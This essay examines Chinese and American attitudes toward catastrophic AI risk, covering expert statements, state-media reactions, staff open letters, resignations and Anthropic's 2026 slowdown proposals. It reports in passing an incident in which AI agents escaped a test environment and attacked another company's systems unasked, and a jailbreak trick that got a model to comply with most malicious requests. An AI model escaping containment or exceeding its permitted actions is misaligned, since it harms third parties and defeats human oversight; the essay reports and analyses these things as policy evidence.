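Wasil and Durgin compared public statements about extreme risks by Chinese and American experts and policymakers. For the Chinese statements, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find further search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized senior academics, company experts and officials. They followed a similar procedure for the American statements, many of which came from congressional hearings.

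They found similar fears on both sides. Scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". A Chinese technical committee told companies in its security requirements to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. One difference was that the requirements also covered political speech, including content that might encourage people to overthrow the socialist system.

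Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their comparison shows that serious warnings exist in both China and the United States but not how common they are. They also left competition between the two countries for future research. Their collection could therefore include a scientist's warning about AI but omit the same scientist's speech about the need to overtake the United States.

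WIRED's *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* (2026) describes a June conference in Beijing that included sessions on recursive self-improvement. The Beijing academy that Huang chairs organized it. The article includes a remark that AI must not have its own "Chernobyl moment". Spider's Web's *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), a Polish report on the article, attributes the remark to an American, Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who took part remotely. Casper said almost everyone in the field agreed, but this is at best second-hand evidence about Chinese researchers.

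Lin (2026) reports nearly the opposite in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik*. She writes that people in China regard fear of losing control of AI as a purely American problem, that developers dismiss the American alarm as hypocrisy, and that the leading companies want to overtake the United States, whatever it takes. Both reports could be accurate, since people who attend sessions on AI risk are probably more worried than the average developer.

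### Company leaders and national standing

In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that as its economy developed, China "should gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding". He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China would always be a follower unless this changed. He wanted Chinese engineers to add to the knowledge that Western engineers had built, which didn't require either side to lose, and he promised to keep releasing DeepSeek's models openly.

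Apparent minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors in May 2026 leaked online that July. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that he used phrases like "historic mission" when predicting that China would escape its dependence on foreign chips, and that the dangers of AGI never came up. The minutes may not be genuine. Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified them, although the leak annoyed Liang enough to make him suspend a fundraising round.

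Even if the accounts of the investor meeting are accurate, Liang's silence about danger there is weak evidence of his risk tolerance. The investors asked most often about training models on Chinese chips. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Liang also co-wrote a DeepSeek paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

His sense of mission does not seem to have made the company frantic, either. According to the minutes, DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and choose at least half of their own projects. If so, they are under much less schedule pressure than NASA was before its accidents.

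Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, came closer to putting progress ahead of caution. Thorbecke quotes him as wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the dangers Americans were debating. He acknowledged a need for balance but suggested that Chinese developers might have to "speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". This is a poor way to manage a catastrophic risk, because speeding up leaves developers less time to prepare for it.

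A belief that followers face little danger better explains Xu's remark. Martin Chorzempa, an economist whom Thompson interviewed, says Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on alignment and security. A developer who believes this could reject a pause and still have a low tolerance for risk. The belief becomes harder to defend as Chinese laboratories catch up, and some Chinese companies seem to be changing. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that several have recently published or commissioned safety tests. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation to guarantee safety "for not just one country, but for all the world".

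Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as regulatory compliance rather than as a research priority of its own. Several people told Asia Society's researchers that American chip restrictions made this worse by leaving less computing power for testing. That may be true, but anyone who wants the restrictions lifted also has a reason to say it.

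### How state media read the slowdown proposals

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging leading AI developers to slow down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the industry analyst Ma Jihua said American companies had become nervous about fast-improving Chinese models: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

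Qi's article attributes the same motive to American politicians who rejected a moratorium to stay ahead of China. On this reading, calls to speed up and to slow down both count as containment, so it is hard to see what American proposal about the pace of AI would seem sincere.

Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) also suggested commercial motives. It said that Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares, that OpenAI had just released a new model, and that strict safety rules would burden latecomers more than established companies. Some Americans were just as suspicious. Former White House official David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competition.

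The accusation of containment had some basis too. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger", and he supported continued limits on chip exports to China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that he also wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead. Because he tied his request for caution to keeping a bloc of democracies ahead of China, Chinese readers had good reason to see it as hostile.

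Coverage like this could make support for a pause look disloyal in China. When Huang and Zeng signed the 2023 letter, they could present the pause as a precaution for everyone. A scientist who supports a pause now may seem to be helping a foreign rival keep its lead, and may depend on the state for funding and promotion. That scientist has a reason to keep quiet even if they are no more willing to risk catastrophe than before. This is an inference from the coverage, not a documented case.

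Chinese experts can still warn about AI in the same newspaper. Chen's article says that the winner of a race could not escape the risks. It quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who feared that American policy was putting the containment of China ahead of safety and long-term risks. It therefore seems acceptable to say that AI is dangerous and that countries must cooperate, but not to advocate joining a slowdown on American terms. Most of the scientists' recent requests stay within these limits.

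### Sincere concern or diplomacy?

Chinese figures who warn about AI may be sincerely worried and see no conflict between that and wanting their country to succeed. Or they may have adopted language that suits Chinese diplomacy.

The timing and audience of Chinese scientists' warnings suggest that they are sincere. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, before governments held summits on it. Huang wrote as early as 2015 that it remained to be seen whether superintelligent machines would be "angels or devils". Logogram found that most of the statements it collected were in Chinese and on local platforms, and many came from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, which makes it unlikely that they were meant to mislead foreigners. Some scientists may still raise the subject mainly to be seen as visionaries. But unofficial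 talks between Chinese and American experts have continued with little publicity, and a participant writes in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that many on both sides share similar concerns.

Officials have a stronger diplomatic motive. China has just founded an international AI organization in Shanghai and is courting developing countries. The day after Xi's speech, Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) presented it as an answer to the world's problems. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese leaders gain more from sharing foreign concerns about safety as their country's models approach the frontier. She leaves open whether their words will lead to action. Asia Society found that regulators still cared mostly about information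 security and politically sensitive content, and it expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress.

The government has nonetheless put the concern into policy. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, covers loss of control and describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. Thorbecke thinks the English version, released at the same time, was clearly meant for Western readers. But she also argues that a party so concerned with control has little reason to allow AI it can't control. If she is right, officials could be sincerely worried about the danger for entirely national reasons.

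Decisions that involve a sacrifice would be better evidence than more speeches. If regulators delayed a powerful model that only Chinese customers would use, they would gain little diplomatically and lose some economic benefit. Restrictions on foreign access would be more ambiguous. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering such restrictions for the most advanced Chinese models. Arcesati points out that the regulators could be worried about alignment or about leaking know-how.

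Spending on safety would also help to separate the two interpretations, especially if Chinese developers approached the one-third share proposed at the 2023 dialogue. It would help too if Chinese companies took the lead, because Chinese scientists or officials who still supported limits on the most capable systems would then be giving up an advantage, which nobody in China had to do in 2023.

### Translation and censorship

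Readers who rely on English versions can easily get a distorted picture. In the official translation of his July speech, Xi wants to "strengthen the line of security", while ChinaTalk translates the phrase as reinforcing "the safety baseline". Chinese uses the same word, *anquan*, for safety and security, so the translator decides whether Xi seems to be talking about national security or technical safety. MIRI's memo quotes his call to keep AI under human control but stops just before his objection to overstretching national security. Someone reading only the memo would miss that he combined a warning about AI with a complaint about other countries' policies.

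A Foreign Ministry remark from September is similarly hard to interpret. The spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which Western readers could take as a dismissal of AI risk. Qi describes the remark as a response to the slowdown debate. But according to the later *Global Times* investigation, Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security, so he may have been objecting to fear of China.

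Visiting China doesn't entirely solve the problem. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the people its author met were trying hard to make a good impression. *The Beijing News* then covered the visit and suggested it had shown the foreign experts that China could make innovative breakthroughs.

Censorship affects what scientists say. Logogram explains that experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat messages officials have told them to promote, but have considerable freedom where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Huang's early writing on superintelligence is therefore better evidence of his own beliefs than another scientist's warning after Xi's speech is of theirs. The lack of public calls for China to slow down is even weaker evidence of what scientists believe, because one who privately wanted a pause would now have good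 reason not to say so.

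## What AI company staff have done: letters, refusals and resignations

Staff at American AI companies can object in public more freely than most of their Chinese counterparts, and in 2026 many did. Well over a thousand employees signed letters asking for limits on AI, and a few resigned. An act is usually better evidence of someone's attitudes than a survey answer if they risk or give up something by doing it. But people risk very little by signing a letter that their chief executive has also signed, so some of these acts are much stronger evidence than others.

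### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but they later disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

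In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. They labelled it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still refused to back down (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

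Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that some staff at these two competitors asked their own leaders to keep refusing the same two uses, in a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder gives an early count of 175 signers at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signers, according to Fortune (2026), and employees of both companies had also backed Anthropic in a court filing, in a personal capacity.

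In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, the signers accused the government of exploiting competition between the companies by dividing them "with fear that the other will give in", which could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. In AI races, too, each competitor expects its restraint to benefit a less scrupulous one. The signers' fear that another company would give in was reasonable, since OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

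In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* says they worried that harmful uses could happen without employees' knowledge. They were objecting partly to secrecy, which had kept most Manhattan Project scientists from knowing what others were doing.

The courts have since disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August a federal judge in California called one of the two designations "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it wouldn't carry out national-security work.

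The dispute shows that officials can appeal to national security, and punish a company that resists, without winning over everyone who builds AI. The signers at Google and OpenAI were asking their employers to turn down business that Anthropic had lost. But they hadn't necessarily rejected national duty. One of their two limits would protect Americans from their own government, and an engineer could insist on it out of patriotism. Anthropic had also been willing to work for the military on other terms.

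The dispute provides almost no evidence about tolerance for catastrophic risk, because neither limit concerned the speed of AI development or the chance of losing control of AI. Someone could firmly defend both limits and still want their company to build superintelligence first.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The staff letter of 28 July 2026 was much more relevant to catastrophic risk. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

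*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) begins with the leading companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research. If they do, capabilities could advance too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

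The signers therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort" to create technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the ability to slow down later, with support from a third party.

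The letter uses shared-human framing, describing a danger to society at large and naming no rival, but its signers ask only the US government to act. Nolan suggests that they worded it carefully because of American politics, since the Trump administration had just restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Signers who wanted to please Washington could have written about American leadership, as a company letter dated four days earlier did in its title, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its 235 signers included Nvidia and Amazon, and it argued against treating closed models as inherently safer than models anyone can download, as Willison (2026) explains in *Open letters about AI development*. Many of the companies making this national appeal had a commercial interest in the outcome.

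OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the staff letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies' support made the request more credible in Washington, but it also meant that signing wasn't an act of defiance.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this way about its safety. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's misbehaving models or the end of humanity. The blogger thezvi reprints this criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and agrees that the wording is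 ambiguous, but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and right because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger was.

The signers' comments show that their views differed widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good if governments or companies did it carelessly, and signed because he wanted any attempt to be well planned. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.

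### Who signed, and how quickly

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. thezvi counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August. The number grew by only 17% in five days, which suggests that organizers had collected most of the signatures before publication.

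Many signers were senior, including Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Others were not researchers, including recruiters, a public-sector account executive and a content producer. Staff of Elon Musk's AI company were conspicuously missing, in thezvi's view.

On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures with the number of employees that LinkedIn listed for each company. thezvi reprints his figures:

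| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic's staff are five times as cautious as Google's. But the figures can't support this.

LinkedIn totals depend on who keeps a profile and what they write in it, and they mix researchers with salespeople in proportions that probably differ between companies. The staff total in the Google row seems to cover only DeepMind, since thezvi uses it to compare DeepMind's size with OpenAI's, but the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. DeepMind's share is therefore probably lower than 1.9%, and the share for all of Google would be far lower still. Trask counted signatures by searching the letter's web page for company names,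 and may have counted some people twice because the page repeats the employer beside each comment.

Signatures also depend on recruitment, because employees can't sign a letter they haven't heard about, and thezvi thinks the organizers concentrated on prominent people. If the organizers knew more people at Anthropic, its share would be higher even if staff at every company held the same views.

Employers probably also influenced how many people signed. When a chief executive and several co-founders sign, employees may feel encouraged or even expected to follow. Yet almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names. Some may have feared consequences at work, while others may have disliked publicity.

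Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it presumably attracts people who were already worried about AI. This selection effect could explain its higher share of signers even if nothing its staff heard at work changed their minds. The 90% who didn't sign can't all be indifferent to catastrophe. Some probably never saw the letter, some may have wanted stronger wording, and others may have distrusted the government.

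Even a perfect count of signers wouldn't measure risk tolerance, because the letter is about slowing down together. Take researcher B from the earlier sum, who accepts a risk of up to 14% while the rival has a 50% chance of continuing alone. Suppose a verified international agreement cut that chance to 10%. With B's other numbers unchanged, the ceiling would fall to

0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 2.8%.

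If the project's own risk is 10%, B will keep working without the agreement but want to stop with it, even though B minds losing just as much either way. A researcher with a strong sense of national mission could therefore sincerely sign "Pacing the Frontier" and still oppose any American pause that didn't bind China.

### Three signers after the letter

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and David Robinson signed the letter on the first day. By early October, Coxon and Robinson had resigned, while Hubinger had publicly confirmed Coxon's warning and stayed.

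Coxon, 27, had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September, four days before Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly as they would (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

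Resigning cost him much more than signing a letter would have. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), when the company was reportedly heading for a stock-market valuation of up to $2 trillion. He still had a financial interest in AI because he kept his OpenAI shares, but the loss makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing for his employer.

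Coxon also gave the closest thing to an insider's account of how fear of rivals affects staff. He told Axios he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", and that this could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the effect works partly through exaggerated beliefs about rivals, which better information could correct. He mentioned an American company as well as China, so patriotism can't be the whole explanation. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure would lead to later.

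Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what the company's staff believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He thought Anthropic was trying its best.

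The 10% is Hubinger's estimate of the risk, not the risk he is willing to accept. It covers AI from every developer, including those he can't influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 10% if he leaves and 9.9% if he stays and works on alignment. Someone with almost no tolerance for catastrophe would then have good reason to stay. His estimate therefore doesn't establish the level of risk at which he thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models.

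David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought that hurrying from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear power plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

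The problem Robinson complained about is more like the schedule pressure and repeated near misses at NASA than like a national mission. His former job gave him an unusually good view of it, but a person who resigns over safety is not a typical employee.

Coxon and Robinson could explain themselves publicly, unlike Joseph Rotblat when he left Los Alamos. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views within a day or so. Speaking from inside a company may still be risky. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. It also notes that the news site TechCrunch, in its story on Robinson's resignation, reported no connection between the resignation and the dismissals.

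### Should worried staff leave?

Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether to keep working without objecting or demand different conditions. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, explicitly called for resignations in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The people he addressed have the best reason to think that staying reduces the danger.

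Resigning takes skilled labour away from a company, may embarrass it into changing, and frees the person to speak. An AI company with many respected safety researchers can look more responsible than it is, so their departure could give outsiders a more accurate picture.

People usually defend staying by arguing that the work will go on anyway and that somebody less careful may lead it. Samuel Marks, who runs another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He also said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that researchers need more powerful AI to make its successors safe. But he called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favoured both voluntary and binding limits on speed.

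Staff can also influence a company from inside, if managers listen. Hubinger told the public how worried he was without resigning, and *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that his post had over 42 million views. The post may have carried more weight because he still had the job of solving the problem.

Money is another possible reason to stay. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, so many employees could expect to become rich. An employee might sincerely believe that their presence makes AI safer and also have a financial reason to believe it.

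Resignations could also make a company more tolerant of risk without changing anyone's mind. If 20 of 100 employees would accept at most a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other 80 would accept up to 10%, their average limit is 8.4%. If half of the cautious group leaves, the average rises to 9.1%. Surveys taken before and after might seem to show that the company's rhetoric had made employees more tolerant of risk, when only who worked there had changed. The effect on decisions could be larger than the change in the average if the people who left wrote the safety reports.

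### Who defends the work on national grounds?

Around 20 of the 70 comments on the first day's list mention a race or competitive pressure, but only three name China. Jeff Klingner and Michael Thiessen, both at Google, saw China as a possible partner in slowing down. Alex Zhao of OpenAI saw a "geopolitical arms race with China" as a much greater threat than competition between American companies, which he thought could coordinate fairly easily.

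Zhao feared that the arms race would lead to "terribly excessive safety risks", and compared it with the Manhattan Project's decision to test a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. The comparison is misleading because the physicists had practically ruled out ignition. But his comment shows that at least one researcher at a frontier developer shares the worry about national competition. He was predicting how other people would behave, and didn't say that talk of such competition had changed how much risk he would accept himself.

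Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, made the clearest national argument. He wrote that the United States "should maintain its edge in AI" and shouldn't slow down while its competitors advance. But he supported pacing tools, provided that any slowdown was international, enforceable and designed to stop countries outside it from gaining an advantage. His position is close to researcher B's.

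Christian Ryan of Anthropic came closer to democratic-bloc framing. Writing as a foreign national, he wrote that an effort backed by the United States was essential both for "the liberties of the free world" and for everyone's prosperity. His support for limits drew on both loyalty to a bloc and concern for humanity.

These comments suggest that someone can have national feeling and still support pacing, but they can't show how common national motives are among AI company staff. An employee who thinks any slowdown would let China win had little reason to sign this letter. That employee also had less need to organize another one, because the government's Action Plan already put winning the race first.

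## What AI companies say about rivals, safety and slowing down

AI companies had helped to shape the Action Plan. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what the plan should contain, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sent proposals. In 2026 Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five long texts about AI, rivals and safety. In January Amodei thought slowing down was impossible, but by September he was proposing it.

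Company texts show what executives will defend to officials, customers and investors. They are poor evidence of researchers' private views, because researchers may disagree with what their company publishes. But many of those researchers read the texts, and some presumably chose their employer because of them.

### What four companies wanted from the Action Plan

OpenAI used democratic-bloc framing, contrasting American-led AI built on democratic principles with authoritarian AI built under the Chinese Communist Party. It took DeepSeek's success as a sign that America's lead was narrow. It wanted freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government.

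Anthropic also named China as the rival and asked for tighter limits on chip exports there. But it wanted the government to get better at testing AI models, including American ones, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Meta argued that to compete with China, America needed models anyone could download.

Most of these requests suited the company making them. OpenAI needed data, for example, and Meta was giving its models away. This fits Abiri's view that the race argument persists partly because it suits companies that dislike oversight. Anthropic's proposals fit that view less well, since government testing would cause the company some trouble, though chip limits would hold back its Chinese competitors.

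Companies that cited the same rival therefore disagreed about whether the rivalry was a reason for more safety testing. None of them asked for slower development, but they were advising a government that had announced it wanted American dominance in AI and so was unlikely to welcome such a request.

### Anthropic's case for a long lead

In January 2026 Amodei published a 19,000-word essay warning that AI might seize power, help autocrats repress people or let individuals make biological weapons. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* reports that he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) recounts that he considered it fundamentally impossible for democracies to slow down, because autocracies would carry on without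 restraint. In the earlier calculation about researchers A and B, his view corresponds to an *r* close to 100%.

In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi supported export controls but thought that describing the situation so adversarially made a good outcome less likely. He also complained that Amodei was in effect affirming a commitment to racing when he said that others would go ahead regardless.

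In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) described two imagined futures. In the one the company wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. In the other, they are only a few months ahead because Chinese developers have kept getting American chips and copying American models. Anthropic put the actual gap at several months or more, but admitted that such estimates were uncertain.

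Its political reason for wanting a lead was that the CCP might use the best AI for automated repression and military advantage. Its safety reason was that if Chinese developers were close behind, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and fear of falling behind might keep governments from regulating. Race models predict something similar when competitors know they are nearly level.

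Most of Anthropic's evidence for the safety argument concerns carelessness in China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about what a Chinese developer would do with a lead, but they aren't evidence that American companies become more careful when they are further ahead.

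Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, might have been a better example of the restraint that a lead over rivals could allow. The company released it in April only to selected partners. But Anthropic mentioned it mainly as a sign that AI was accelerating and that the US government had to act soon.

Aschenbrenner had suggested giving up some of the American lead for safety, but it is also unclear how much of it Anthropic wanted to give up. In the good future Anthropic described, the lead is still growing in 2028. The company asked for tighter chip controls, action against the copying of American models, and more exports of American AI, none of which would make an American developer more careful. It did support safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expected to go best if the United States was well ahead.

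### From testing models to slowing down

In June, Amodei proposed rules for American companies in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that would regulate AI somewhat like aircraft. Outside experts would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. Before June, Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices, because it thought the risks were too poorly understood for stricter laws.

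Amodei still took a hard line on rivals. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wanted a coalition of democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Amadori, in *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, objected that such a coalition would still leave everyone racing and cutting corners. He also thought that governments needed to restrict the development of powerful AI, whereas Amodei's rules mainly affected its release.

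Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September by proposing that companies improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

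He also thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act in the world. He said studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He believed researchers could learn far more from today's models and, if slowing down gave them an extra year or two, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

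His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help with some of this, because coordination between competitors can be legally difficult.
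3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments are complying.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Puel notes that no AI company had made a unilateral commitment of this kind before, but calls the measures modest. Having evaluators in the building doesn't slow development by itself, but it could if they found a problem and the company paused to fix it. Later agreements on speed would also be hard to trust without evaluators in place.

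Amodei's plan would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the CCP, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them, and to act against smuggling. Yet he also used shared-human framing, and *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that "we owe it to humanity to try".

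### How much time the lead would buy

Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers and both have been advancing at the same speed. If the Americans keep going at full speed, they will reach any given level of capability six months before the Chinese do. They can therefore delay reaching it by up to six months without falling behind.

However they spread the delay, they gain six months, because the time gained can't exceed their lead. At half speed, the lead would last 12 months, in which they would make as much progress as they could have made in six at full speed. At three-quarters speed, it would last 24 months, in which they would make 18 months' progress.

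Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, which matches the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted in May. If the lead was only several months, as Anthropic thought then, his limit would allow much less unless the lead grew or China also slowed down. Without Chinese cooperation, the slowdown plan needs a longer lead to work as he hoped, so the demand for chip controls has a practical purpose as well as a patriotic one. This also helps explain why Chinese commentators took the plan as an attempt to hold their country back.

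The limit may be looser than this sum implies. Anthropic says Chinese developers stay close partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy and would probably slow them down too. Waiting is therefore less risky for a leader whose rivals depend heavily on copying.

### How executives and officials replied

Other executives supported Amodei. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders at Google also agreed, and that all these responses came within 24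 hours.

Executives risk little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, as long as no company has actually done so. Connor Martin, the expert whom the Council on Foreign Relations interviewed, said the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. This dilemma would exist even if China had no AI companies. Martin also saw a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will sooner or later invent whatever is possible. That belief can make a pause seem pointless even to someone with no national feeling.

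The administration put winning first. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. A few days before Amodei's essay, he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

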